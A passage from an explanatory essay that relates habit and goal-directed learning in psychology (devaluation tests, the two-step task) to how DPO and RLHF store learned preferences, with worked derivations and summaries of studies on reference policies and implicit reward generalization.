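| Model-based | The next step only | Blue (right) | Blue (right) |

Ordinary outcome devaluation corresponds to the version with swapped coins, because it changes what an outcome is worth but not how to reach it. A successor learner therefore passes a devaluation test. Its action is goal-directed by the psychological definition, but passing doesn't show that the learner plans step by step. It could still choose a route that no longer leads where it used to.

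*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes how experimenters can set up the same comparison with sequences of pictures and ask people at the end which starting picture they prefer. In one such experiment, 58 people each played twenty games. In each game, they watched the sequences without having to act, relearned the later parts with the rewards swapped, the transitions swapped or nothing changed, and then rated the two starting pictures. People shifted their preference more when the rewards were swapped than when the transitions were swapped (p < .01), but they shifted far more when the transitions were swapped than when nothing changed. They took longest to answer after the transitions were swapped.

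No single learner explains these results. Cached values predict no shift in either condition, a full model predicts equal shifts, and a pure successor representation predicts no shift after the transitions change. A mixture of the successor representation and model-based computation fits, and the slower answers suggest that people used the more laborious model-based computation when they needed it. A simpler process than planning at the moment of choice could also be involved. A person who mentally replays the whole sequence during a pause can correct the stored prediction for the starting picture before the choice.

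People might also be worse at learning new transitions than new rewards, and a model-based learner with this weakness would produce the same difference. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026), which tested 130 low-risk drinkers on a related task, simulated such a learner with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. But in the experiment with 58 people, participants reached the learning criterion about equally fast in both conditions, which counts against this explanation.

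### The two-step task

Researchers can look for signs of each kind of learning in every choice a person makes, instead of changing something once and testing afterwards. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the two-step task to do this in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). Seventeen people each completed 201 trials, and each trial began with a choice between two symbols. One symbol led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances changed slowly, so people had to keep learning.

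The informative trials are the ones with a rare transition. Suppose you choose the symbol that usually leads to blue, land on pink instead, and win. Model-free learning strengthens the choice that came before the win, so you choose the same symbol again. A model-based learner reasons that pink has turned out well and that the other symbol is the better way to get there. With invented numbers, if the best pink option is now worth 0.7 and the best blue one 0.5, the two symbols are worth:

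usually blue: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

usually pink: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

A model-free learner is more likely to repeat a choice after any win. A model-based learner has reason to switch after a win that followed a rare transition, and to stay after a loss that followed one.

People did some of each. They repeated choices more after a win, but the kind of transition also changed the effect of winning, and both findings were very clear across the group. Individuals varied. The model-free sign was positive in 14 of the 17 and the model-based sign in 10. Daw, Gershman and colleagues then fitted a mixture of the two kinds of value:

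Q = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

The median w was 0.39, meaning 39% weight on model-based values.

That figure varies between studies. The median weight was 0.43 in the study by Friedel and colleagues, and 0.70 in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* (Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues, 2016), whose participants were young and highly educated. People may also lack a reason to plan. According to *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), the extra effort of planning earns no extra money in the original task. People relied on planning more in a version where it did earn more money, but that version also had fixed transitions and some negative rewards, either of which might have encouraged planning for other reasons.

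The brain scans from the 2011 experiment complicate the picture of two separate systems. Activity in the ventral striatum normally follows prediction errors, which researchers had assumed came from model-free learning alone. Daw, Gershman and colleagues found that model-based predictions contributed too, and that they contributed more in people whose choices were more model-based (r² = .28). The brain may still learn in two ways, but the two kinds of value seem to be combined in the same place rather than kept separate until one determines the choice.

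A high model-based score, like a passed devaluation test, rules out pure cached values but doesn't show that the person looks ahead step by step. The successor representation makes the same predictions for the two-step task as a full model does, because the probabilities of reaching each screen never change.

### How well do the tests agree?

If habits rely on cached values and goal-directed actions rely on computed ones, people who score as more model-based on the two-step task should be more sensitive to devaluation. At least three teams have tested this prediction.

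Friedel and colleagues had men learn which pictures brought chocolate milk and which brought tomato juice, then let them eat chocolate pudding or tomato soup until they wanted no more. The men also did the two-step task. Among the 13 who completed both tasks properly, the rank correlation between sensitivity to devaluation and the model-based score was 0.71. The correlation with the fitted weight w was 0.50. With so few people, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.9.

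*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) combined the two tests in one online task with 90 players. Each choice cost one cent and could earn a gold or a silver coin, depending on which game was being played. After 200 trials, players read that the container for one color was full, so further coins of that color were worth nothing. They then made 20 more decisions without seeing any results. Players who always responded for the valuable coins and never for the worthless ones got the maximum sensitivity score of 10. Many people scored close to 10 and many close to 0. A model-based score one standard deviation higher went with 1.26 more points of sensitivity (p = .004), which works out to a correlation of about 0.30. The players who kept responding for both coins had shown no sign of model-based learning during training.

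A possible weakness is that players could tell from the screen color which coin was at stake, so they could have stopped responding without using anything they had learned by playing. Gillan and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 95 people and a single game, in which avoiding the worthless coin meant choosing the symbol that usually led to the other one. The model-based score again predicted sensitivity (p = .0002).

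Sjoerds and colleagues used the slips-of-action task, with animal pictures as outcomes and crosses over the ones that had lost their value. Among the 25 people they analyzed, the rank correlation between sensitivity to this loss of value and the model-based score was 0.43. The raw scores on the two measures shared only 5.5% of their variance.

| Study | People analyzed | How the outcome lost its value | Correlation with the model-based score | Relation to the model-free score |
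|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedel and colleagues | 13 | Eating a food until full | 0.71 | None found |
| Gillan and colleagues, first experiment | 90 | Message that a container was full | About 0.30 | None found (p = .67) |
| Sjoerds and colleagues | 25 | Crosses over pictures | 0.43 | 0.17, not significant |

Scores on the two tests are correlated, but too weakly for one test to replace the other. Measurement error, which lowers any correlation, accounts for some of the weakness. General ability may account for some of the correlation. Sjoerds and colleagues found that people with better visual short-term memory scored higher on both tasks, and that little of the direct relation remained after controlling for memory. The relation also came mainly from people who responded more reliably for valuable outcomes, and actual slips were not significantly related to the model-based score. Gillan and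 colleagues, however, found that differences in how well people understood the instructions did not account for their result.

The results in the right-hand column of the table are the bigger problem for the theory. If habits come from model-free learning, people with stronger model-free learning should persist more, but they didn't in any of these studies. The studies support the goal-directed half of the proposal, that people who build a model of the task can use it when an outcome loses its value. They give no evidence that cached values produce the persistence in people who don't build one. The experiments may have involved too little training to form strong habits, or habits may not be cached values.

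### Habits without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig take the second view. In their model, a habit gets stronger each time the subject performs an action in a given situation, whatever follows. Writing H for the strength of the habit, the update for the action performed is:

new H(s, a) = H(s, a) + α × (1 − H(s, a))

The strengths of the other actions shrink, and the rule has no reward term. Reward matters only because it leads the goal-directed system to repeat an action until the habit can sustain it. If α is 0.01, a rat that presses 100 times without doing anything else reaches a strength of 0.63, and one that presses 500 times reaches 0.99. These happen to be the amounts of training in Adams's experiment, where only the rats that pressed 500 times kept pressing for a devalued food.

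Acting on cached values is close to the older idea that a situation triggers a response directly. According to the editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021), cached values and classic habits both depend on having acted before, and both reflect past rewards more than current goals. But a learner with cached values still compares the expected rewards of its options and takes the better one. In the model of Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, the habit system doesn't compare rewards at all.

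Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in people in a preregistered study, *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. They varied how often participants made a response independently of the response's value. Responses made more often became stronger habits. These habits were largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit, which would explain why model-free scores fail to predict persistence.

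The two-step data give the repetition account mixed support. As it predicts, participants in the 2011 experiment tended to repeat their first-stage choice from the previous trial whether or not it had been rewarded. But if that tendency reflected habit strength, the people who repeated most should have been least sensitive to devaluation. Gillan and colleagues found no relation in their first experiment, and in their second the people who repeated most were slightly more sensitive (p = .024).

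*Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) offers a reply based on sequences of actions. In one experiment it cites, rats learned two sequences, each earning a different food. Devaluing one food did not reduce the individual responses, which looked like habits, but it did reduce the sequence that had earned that food. This is hard to explain if a well-practiced sequence is a habit and habits contain no information about value. Cached values don't explain it either, because devaluing the food wouldn't have changed the sequence's cached value. The paper proposes that the rats chose whole sequences for their outcomes, then performed the individual responses automatically.

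Some of Adams's results are hard to explain on either account. Giving rats free pellets while the lever was out of reach made them insensitive to devaluation. The rats didn't press during that time, so repetition could not have strengthened the response, and prediction errors after a press could not have raised the cached value of pressing.

The dispute matters for policies trained by DPO because it means that the absence of a reward estimate can't be used to identify a habit. If Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig are right, a policy can be thoroughly habitual without any estimate of reward, just by having become more likely to respond in a certain way. If Daw, Niv and Dayan are right, a habit does contain such an estimate, in the form of a cached value. So checking whether a trained network contains a value signal wouldn't show whether it acts from goals or from habit.

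### Planning in the wrong state

Garrett, Allan and Daw also challenge the inference, arguing that a fully model-based learner can ignore devaluation if it infers that the devaluation happened in a different state from the one it is now in. A state here is the learner's best guess about which rules currently apply. A rat that gets sick from pellets in its home cage might conclude that pellets are bad there but that pellets from the lever are still good. When it returns to the lever, it plans correctly from the false belief that the pellet will be good, and so it presses.

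Such a mistake could grow with training. The longer a rat has eaten good pellets next to the lever, the more reason it has to treat a single bad experience elsewhere as a separate case. More training would then make the rat more persistent, and psychologists usually take that pattern as the best evidence of a habit.

The brain-damage studies are evidence against the wrong-state account as a general explanation. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum leaves overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation. The habit account predicts this, but the wrong-state account would have to explain why the damage improves a rat's guess about which rules apply. Gillan and colleagues' experiments are also hard for the wrong-state account to explain. The players learned during the game that a coin was worthless. Just before the final decisions in the first experiment, they had four seconds to collect any coins they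 liked from a display, and took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. How strongly a player avoided the worthless coins in this test was not clearly related to whether that player kept responding for them.

In most devaluation experiments with animals, though, the outcome loses its value in one place and the test happens in another, and a rat can't report which rules it thinks apply. An experimenter can narrow the possibilities by offering the food next to the lever, without letting the rat press for it. If the rat refuses the food there and later keeps pressing, a belief that the food is still good in that place doesn't explain the pressing.

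## Where does DPO keep the preferences it has learned?

DPO stores preferences in the same weights that generate the text, as changes in probability. Training makes some responses more likely than they were under the reference policy and others less likely, and the learned preference is the difference between the two policies. We can work out much of this on paper because DPO's training rule is a known formula.

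### The best policy for a given reward

DPO starts from the goal of RLHF's second stage, which is to find the policy that maximizes

average reward − β × (divergence from the reference policy)

For each prompt, the divergence is the average of log(π(y)/πref(y)) over the responses y that the policy π generates. π(y) and πref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the response, and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to responses that the reference policy rarely generates. The coefficient β, a positive number that the developer chooses, sets how strongly divergence is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

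This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues took from earlier work:

π*(y) = πref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of πref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algebra behind the solution is short, and Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, goes through every step. Dividing the objective by β and rearranging gives

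log Z − (divergence of π from π*)

The policy does not affect log Z. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best π is π*.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each of them half the time, β is 1, and the rewards are 2 for A and 0 for B. Then:

A: 0.5 × e² = 3.69

B: 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.50

π*(A) = 3.69 / (3.69 + 0.50) = 88%

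The best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving one response over another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and A's reward is higher by 2, the best policy gives A 60% of the time when β is 5 and 98% when β is 0.5. At 0.1, a common setting, the odds grow by a factor of nearly 500 million. A trained policy can therefore give a response almost every time even though people preferred it only moderately.

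### From rewards to probabilities and back

The formula turns a reward into a policy. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(π*(y)/πref(y)) + β × log Z

Nobody can compute Z for real text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁴⁹ possible answers of 53 tokens, which is the length of a short summary. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and because both responses answer the same prompt, the term with Z cancels:

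r(A) − r(B) = β × log(π*(A)/πref(A)) − β × log(π*(B)/πref(B))

DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π* and adjusts its weights until the right-hand side predicts people's choices. For a pair in which people preferred response w to response l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × log(π(w)/πref(w)) − β × log(π(l)/πref(l)))

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), the same curve that turns a reward gap into a probability of being preferred. Lambert stresses that this amounts to fitting a reward model, although people often describe DPO as training a policy with no reward involved. The score that DPO fits is the implicit reward:

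implicit reward of y = β × log(π(y)/πref(y))

In the example, the implicit rewards are 0.57 for A and −1.43 for B. The original rewards were 2 and 0, so both implicit rewards are too low by 1.43, which is log Z, but the gap is still 2. Comparisons can't reveal this shift, because adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither people's predicted choices nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function compatible with the Bradley–Terry model can be converted to an implicit reward by such a shift, so no other information is lost. The implicit reward can therefore rank two answers to one question but can't show whether both were good or both were poor. A separate reward model has the same limitation if it learns from the same comparisons.

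### What a comparison changes

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to the probability, under the current policy's implicit rewards, that people would prefer the rejected response. This weight resembles the prediction error in model-free learning, since a surprising label changes the policy more than an expected one. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every implicit reward is 0 and every pair gets a weight of 0.5.

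If 100 people compare A and B and the reward gap is 2, about 88 should choose A. Once the policy gives A 88% of the time, each of the 88 votes for A pushes it toward A with a weight of 0.12, and each of the 12 votes for B pushes it back with a weight of 0.88. These pushes cancel, so the policy stops changing. In the original DPO experiments, a version without these weights could cause the model's text to degenerate.

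The policy settles only because some people chose B. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, and if every label favors A, the loss keeps falling as the probability of A approaches 100%, whatever the value of β. In practice, developers stop training long before that, and a network that learns from many pairs at once can't fit each one separately.

The loss also depends only on the two responses in a pair. Suppose there is a third response, C, which nobody ever compared with the others, and the reference policy gives A 40%, B 40% and C 20%. Two quite different policies then fit the comparisons equally well:

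| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| A gains probability | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| A loses probability | 30% | 4% | 66% |

In both trained policies, A is about 7.4 times as likely as B, and the loss measures only that ratio. The last row is realistic, since Lambert reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one more than the preferred one. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows why this should be expected when the reference policy has first been fine-tuned on the preferred responses, as is common. The reference policy already fits those responses closely, so any move away from it lowers their average log-probability.

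A separate reward model wouldn't remove the uncertainty about C, because its score for C would also be extrapolated from comparisons that didn't include C. If that score were 3.5, RLHF would produce the policy in the last row.

### Swapping the rewards

If people's tastes in the two responses reverse, so that A is now worth 0 and B is worth 2, the formula for the best policy gives A a probability of only 12%. The trained policy will keep giving A 88% until someone retrains it, because its weights haven't changed and it doesn't evaluate the formula when it answers. A learner with cached values behaves the same way when an outcome loses its value and the test provides no feedback.

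Even retraining on new comparisons may not fully update the policy. If the developer uses the original reference policy, the best policy gives A a 12% probability. With the already trained policy as the reference, the new reward gap only cancels the old one, and the best policy gives A 50%.

The 88% applies to the original prompt. A message saying that A has become useless would change the prompt, and the policy could then give different probabilities. DPO's loss directly constrains the policy only on the prompts in its training data. We therefore can't tell from the derivation whether the message would lower A's probability to 12%, leave it at 88% or put it somewhere in between, which depends on how the network generalizes.

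### What a reward model lets a developer recompute

A developer who used RLHF may still have the reward model. If the developer knows how tastes have changed and can edit the model's scores to match, they can use the edited scores in several ways, some of which take more resources than others.

With only two possible responses, the developer can put the new scores into the formula and get 12% immediately. With real text, Z has too many terms to compute. The developer can instead sample several answers from the reference policy and return the one with the highest score. This needs no training, so the next answer can reflect the change. In the example, four samples from the 50/50 reference policy include B at least once 94% of the time. Four samples from the trained policy, which still writes B only 12% of the time, include it 40% of the time.

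This method requires generating several complete answers to every question. The original DPO paper tested it on a dialogue task with up to 128 answers per question, by which point the gains had leveled off, and called it impractical even for moderate numbers of answers.

The developer can also train a new policy on the edited scores, which takes computing time but no new human labels. Swamy and colleagues did something similar with unedited scores. They sampled 25 summaries for each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the best and the worst. Each training run, on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, took at most eight hours. A policy retrained on edited scores needs no more computing time per answer than the old policy, but it stores its rewards just as rigidly.

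A developer who used DPO and kept the reference policy has much the same options, because the two policies together assign an implicit reward to any response. In the example, the developer can use them to recover the reward gap of 2, and can flip its sign if tastes are known to have reversed. *From r to Q* also discusses methods that use the ratio between two such models' token probabilities to steer a third model as it generates text. The trained policy alone isn't enough for any of this. It might give A 88% of the time because it learned a reward gap of 2 from an even start, or because the reference policy already gave A 88% of the time and training added nothing.

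| What the developer has kept | Probability of A right after the swap | How to make answers follow the new rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DPO policy only | 88% | Collect new comparisons and retrain |
| RLHF policy only | 88% | Collect new comparisons and retrain |
| RLHF policy, reward model and reference policy | 88% from the policy, 6% from the best of four reference samples | Edit the scores, then sample several answers or retrain |
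| DPO policy and reference policy | 88% from the policy, 6% from the best of four reference samples | Edit the implicit rewards, then sample several answers or retrain |

All the quick options depend on someone knowing how to edit the scores. Without that knowledge, the reward model is as out of date as the policy. It turns a prompt and a response into one number, which doesn't record why people liked the response. In the car example, a developer could subtract a point for each extra sentence, but the developer would have to work out that long answers are a nuisance while driving.

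Sampling answers and scoring them is model-based in a narrow sense, because it evaluates each finished text before choosing one. It doesn't predict how the text will affect the listener. If that effect is the outcome we care about, the reward model's score is itself a cached value.

### Is a DPO policy more habitual than an RLHF policy?

A policy trained by RLHF also answers without its reward model, so after the swap it too gives A 88% of the time. The two finished policies are equally habitual on this test. Their training pipelines differ in that RLHF produces a separate scoring network that a developer can inspect, edit and reuse, while DPO leaves that information in the difference between two policies.

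Most tests of the finished policies have compared the quality of their answers. In the original DPO paper, GPT-4 chose a DPO policy's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a policy trained by PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Lambert reports that DPO did slightly worse in several later comparisons with controlled data, but that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. Preferences stayed the same in all these comparisons, so the results don't show which policy would adapt better if preferences changed.

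### Tokens as action values

So far, a whole response has counted as one action. *From r to Q* derives DPO again with each token as an action that only adds itself to the text. An early token then matters mainly for what it leads to, just as pressing a lever matters for the food. A network gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues prove that these logits can be read as action values. A token's action value is the total future reward expected after choosing it, accounting for the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

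As an invented example, suppose a model names a drink in two tokens, "hot" or "iced" and then "tea" or "coffee". The reference policy names each of the four drinks 25% of the time, β is 1, and only iced tea earns a reward, of 2. The word "iced" earns nothing by itself, but half of its continuations lead to the reward, which makes it worth

log(0.5 × e² + 0.5 × e⁰) = 1.43

The word "hot" is worth 0, so the best policy starts with "iced" 81% of the time. If hot tea later becomes the rewarded drink and iced tea earns nothing, the trained policy still starts with "iced" 81% of the time. Like the cached value of pressing a lever, the value of "iced" is a single number that contains no information about which later reward it came from.

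There is some evidence that DPO spreads credit over tokens in this way. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on people's choices between whole summaries, then examined its implicit reward token by token. They compared a correct summary of a job offer with a copy that changed the salary from 38 to 250 thousand and the entry-level position to a management position. The implicit reward changed mainly at the incorrect details, although no one had labeled individual tokens. This is promising, but it comes from visual inspection of a few examples.

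The same paper shows that, for the best policy, the most probable text is also the text with the highest reward after the penalty. In a test on 256 prompts, a search that kept the five most promising partial summaries raised the model's win rate by 10–15% over ordinary generation. Wider searches produced extremely long summaries and lowered the win rate. This kind of search relies on values stored during training, even though it resembles planning. If the rewards were swapped, it would only find the formerly best answer more reliably.

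Any language model's logits can be read as action values, because any set of logits is optimal for some reward function, although that function may be very irregular. This is true of policies trained by RLHF and of models with no preference training, so it can't establish that DPO policies in particular work by cached values. It would also be true of a policy built by pure repetition, as in the theory of Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, since its probabilities could be rewritten as values too.

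DPO's training rule still differs from pure repetition, because it strengthens whichever of two responses people preferred, even if the model being trained wrote neither.

### When DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

The comparison so far has assumed that both methods find the best policy. Swamy and colleagues prove two theorems about when they find the same one. In the simpler theorem, a bonus for varied answers replaces the reference policy, and a response's score is the log-probability the policy gives it. The theorem assumes that policies and reward models can express the same set of scores. Both methods then fit the same formula to the same comparisons over the same set, so they end up with the same scores. RLHF then looks for the best policy for those scores, which is the policy whose log-probabilities match them, so it ends up with the same policy as DPO.

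The other theorem restores the reference policy. It also assumes that the network can express the best of all possible policies, both with the reference policy in the loss and without it. Neither theorem requires a large dataset or one that covers every kind of response, but both require training to find the exact optimum.

In real training, the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues compared them using the same starting model, the same human comparisons and DPO as the optimizer. The only difference was whether the policy learned directly from the human pairs or from fresh samples ranked by a reward model. The reward-model route did better by about 10–12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. Training on fresh samples ranked this way also improved a policy that had already finished DPO, without any new human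 feedback.

Two further tests supported their explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. The advantage shrank to about one point when the summaries were only two words long, which made writing them barely harder than judging them. It vanished when the reward was word overlap with a particular human-written summary, because a judge that knew that summary could just write it.

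This fits the reading of logits as action values. Taking the logarithm of a policy gives its action values, but deriving a policy from a reward requires a full round of reinforcement learning. DPO has to learn the result of that round directly from the comparisons. Training a reward model can therefore be a better way to learn a preference, even though the final policy has no more access to the reward model than a DPO policy would.

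### The pull of the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs another condition. In their view, the two methods pursue the same objective only if RLHF's best policy makes every preferred response more likely than the rejected one, which requires

log(πref(w)/πref(l)) > −(r(w) − r(l))/β

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 10% and the rejected one 90%, with the same rewards of 2 and 0 and β at 1. The left side is −2.20 and the right side is −2, so the condition fails. The reward gap multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by 7.39, which raises the preferred response's probability to only 45%. The best policy still gives the rejected response more often, because the penalty for moving further from the reference policy would exceed the added reward.

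DPO can reach the same policy as RLHF. If 88 of 100 people choose the preferred response, DPO's loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward is 2, which again gives that response a probability of 45%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whether or not their condition holds. The disagreement they prove arises when every label favors the same response, so that DPO's loss keeps falling as the probability rises past 45% toward 100%. But one-sided labels have this effect even when the condition is met, since they would also push a policy that started at 50% past 88%. The condition correctly identifies when RLHF's best policy ranks the preferred response first, but the two methods differ because the labels are one-sided.

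Yang and colleagues are right that a falling loss can be misleading. If training raises the probability of the preferred response from 10% to 40%, the loss on a pair with one label falls from 0.69 to 0.15, but the policy still gives the rejected response 60% of the time.

They also tested their condition in practice, and it failed for 45.5% of the preference pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct with β at 0.1. The model wouldn't necessarily write the worse answer that often, because every added token lowers the probability of a complete response. A longer answer can therefore be far less probable than a shorter one just because of its length.

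A more direct test showed that DPO's results depend on the policy it starts from. The reference policy was first spoiled by training it on rejected answers from 20–40% of the data. DPO policies that started from these spoiled models had length-adjusted win rates of 15–17%. A modified loss that requires a larger gap between the preferred and rejected responses reached 24–28%.

DPO has the opposite problem when the reference policy is already good. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that DPO and a broad family of similar methods can't improve a policy where it is poor without also moving it away from the reference policy where that was already right. Suppose people prefer A 88% of the time and the reference policy already gives A 88% of the time. DPO still fits a reward gap of 2 and adds it to the reference log-odds, which raises A to 98% because the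 preference is counted in both the reference policy and training. RLHF with the same rewards and the same β has the same best policy, so this problem too comes from the shared objective rather than the missing reward model.

The reference policy also complicates a devaluation test. A model that keeps giving a response after people stop wanting it may have learned to do so from DPO, or may have had that tendency before any preference training. Determining which requires comparing the model with the reference policy.

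## What happens when the wording, the domain or the environment changes?

Researchers have mostly studied how DPO generalizes beyond its training pairs by testing how well the trained policy ranks answers. The policy's implicit reward scores two answers to a prompt, and the ranking is correct if people prefer the answer with the higher score. Researchers can test a separate reward model trained on the same pairs in the same way.

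Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit reward models with separate ones. They trained three open models with 2 or 7 billion parameters on preferences about chat, instructions and summaries. On new pairs from the same dataset, the two kinds of reward model performed about equally well, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from elsewhere, the separate model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments.

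Two of the five settings each changed only one thing. In one, the prompts stayed the same but a different model, Llama 3 8B, wrote the answers. In the other, judges trained on summaries of Reddit posts ranked summaries of news articles. The implicit reward did worse in both. Across all five settings, Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by a mean of 3% and a maximum of 7%, apparently relative to the separate reward models. The difference is consistent but small, and it doesn't show what the implicit reward had failed to learn.

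### Learning words or meanings

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause in how each type of reward model computes its score. A language model turns a prompt and an answer into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A separate reward model computes its score from the representation of the whole answer, while the implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the specific tokens in the answer.

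Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the model can choose among four one-word answers. Training includes only one comparison, in which people preferred "Yes" to "No".

| Policy | Yes | No | Sure | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| After training | 62% | 8% | 15% | 15% |

The network's last layer uses a separate set of weights to compute each token's logit from the hidden representation. If training changes only this layer, each step raises the logit of "Yes", lowers the logit of "No" by the same amount, and leaves the logits of "Sure" and "Never" unchanged. (In the table, the total change is 1 in each direction.) "Sure" loses probability because "Yes" has gained it, although the two mean the same thing. "Never" loses exactly as much, so the implicit reward is no higher for "Sure" than for "Never".

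For a separate reward model whose hidden representations stay fixed, a training step changes the score of any answer y by

change in score(y) = step size × (h(y) · h(w) − h(y) · h(l))

Here h is the hidden representation, w is the preferred training answer and l is the rejected one. The product of two representations is large when they point in similar directions. If the network represents "Sure" and "Yes" similarly, training it to prefer "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure", even though "Sure" never appeared in training.

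Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. Their theorem assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, every training answer is a single token, the implicit reward and the separate reward model can both fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small enough. On pairs of single tokens that never appeared in training, the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate, however long training lasts and however good the representations are. The separate reward model can do much better. After enough training, it correctly ranks every new pair that is ranked correctly by the boundary separating preferred from rejected training answers with the widest margin.

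Ordinary DPO training breaks the first two assumptions. It adjusts the whole network, so training on "Yes" can also change how the network represents the prompt, and that can change the probability of "Sure". Real answers also have many tokens. For these, Razin and colleagues derive a formula that compares each token in a new answer with each token in the training answers. When token a in the new answer meets token b in the preferred one, the comparison gets the coefficient

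c = match − P(a in b's place) − P(b in a's place) + overlap

The match is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The overlap is the chance that the policy would draw the same token in both places. The formula then multiplies c by the similarity of the two contexts.

Suppose the preferred answer contains "agree" and a new answer has "concur" in an equivalent place. The policy gives "agree" 50%, "concur" 40% and some other word 10% in both places, so the overlap is 0.42. For "concur", c is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. If the new answer had also used "agree", c would have been 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. Training on "agree" therefore tends to push "concur" down, because the two words are interchangeable. The rejected answer counts with the opposite sign, so synonyms of rejected words tend to gain. With one-token answers, these effects are equal for all unseen tokens and leave their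 ranking unchanged. In longer answers, these effects can differ between tokens, and the ranking of paraphrases can reverse.

Razin and colleagues observed this reversal in an experiment where they adjusted all the weights. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The team wrote four answers that agreed, which they labeled as preferred, and four that disagreed. They trained both kinds of judge from four small models, three times each, then tested the judges on the original answers and on paraphrases.

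| Answers | Statements | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | From training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | New | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | From training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on the paraphrases. The implicit reward scored 2%, which means it almost always ranked paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement. The training that made it favor agreement in the original wording also made it favor disagreement when the wording changed.

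This experiment shows the difference in an extreme case, since it trains on only eight answers. Razin and colleagues also trained judges on ordinary preference data, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same new answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
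| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | New answers from the same math dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Answers from a different math dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The second math row is the clearest evidence outside the eight-answer experiment, because the implicit reward's accuracy falls from near-perfect to near chance when the subject stays the same but the style of answer changes. The chat results are less clear. Paraphrasing and translating lowered the separate reward model's accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit reward's by only 4.4, so the implicit reward ended up lower because it had started lower. Razin and colleagues attribute its lower starting accuracy to the same sensitivity to wording, since new chat answers also express familiar kinds of content in new words. That is plausible, but this comparison alone doesn't establish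 it.

When the subject changed, the implicit reward did as well as the separate reward model or better. After training on chat, it led by about 10 points on math and code. After training on math, neither did much better than guessing on chat and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the lead on math and code to future work. That lead seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that the separate reward model did better when the material changed from Reddit posts to news articles. One possible explanation is that both of those tasks are summarization, so the change affected wording more than it affected what makes an answer good.

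The dependence on particular words resembles a habit. Someone who wants to express agreement can say "Sure" as easily as "Yes", but in the eight-answer experiment the implicit reward favored the practiced words over others that would have served equally well. Habits are also tied to the situations in which they form, and here the resemblance fails. The implicit reward ranked the original answers perfectly for statements it had never been trained on, and training on chat carried over to math and code. The separate reward model copes with paraphrases, but this doesn't show that it is goal-directed, because its score is also a cached value and these tests never changed what people wanted.

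### Is it easier to judge than to write?

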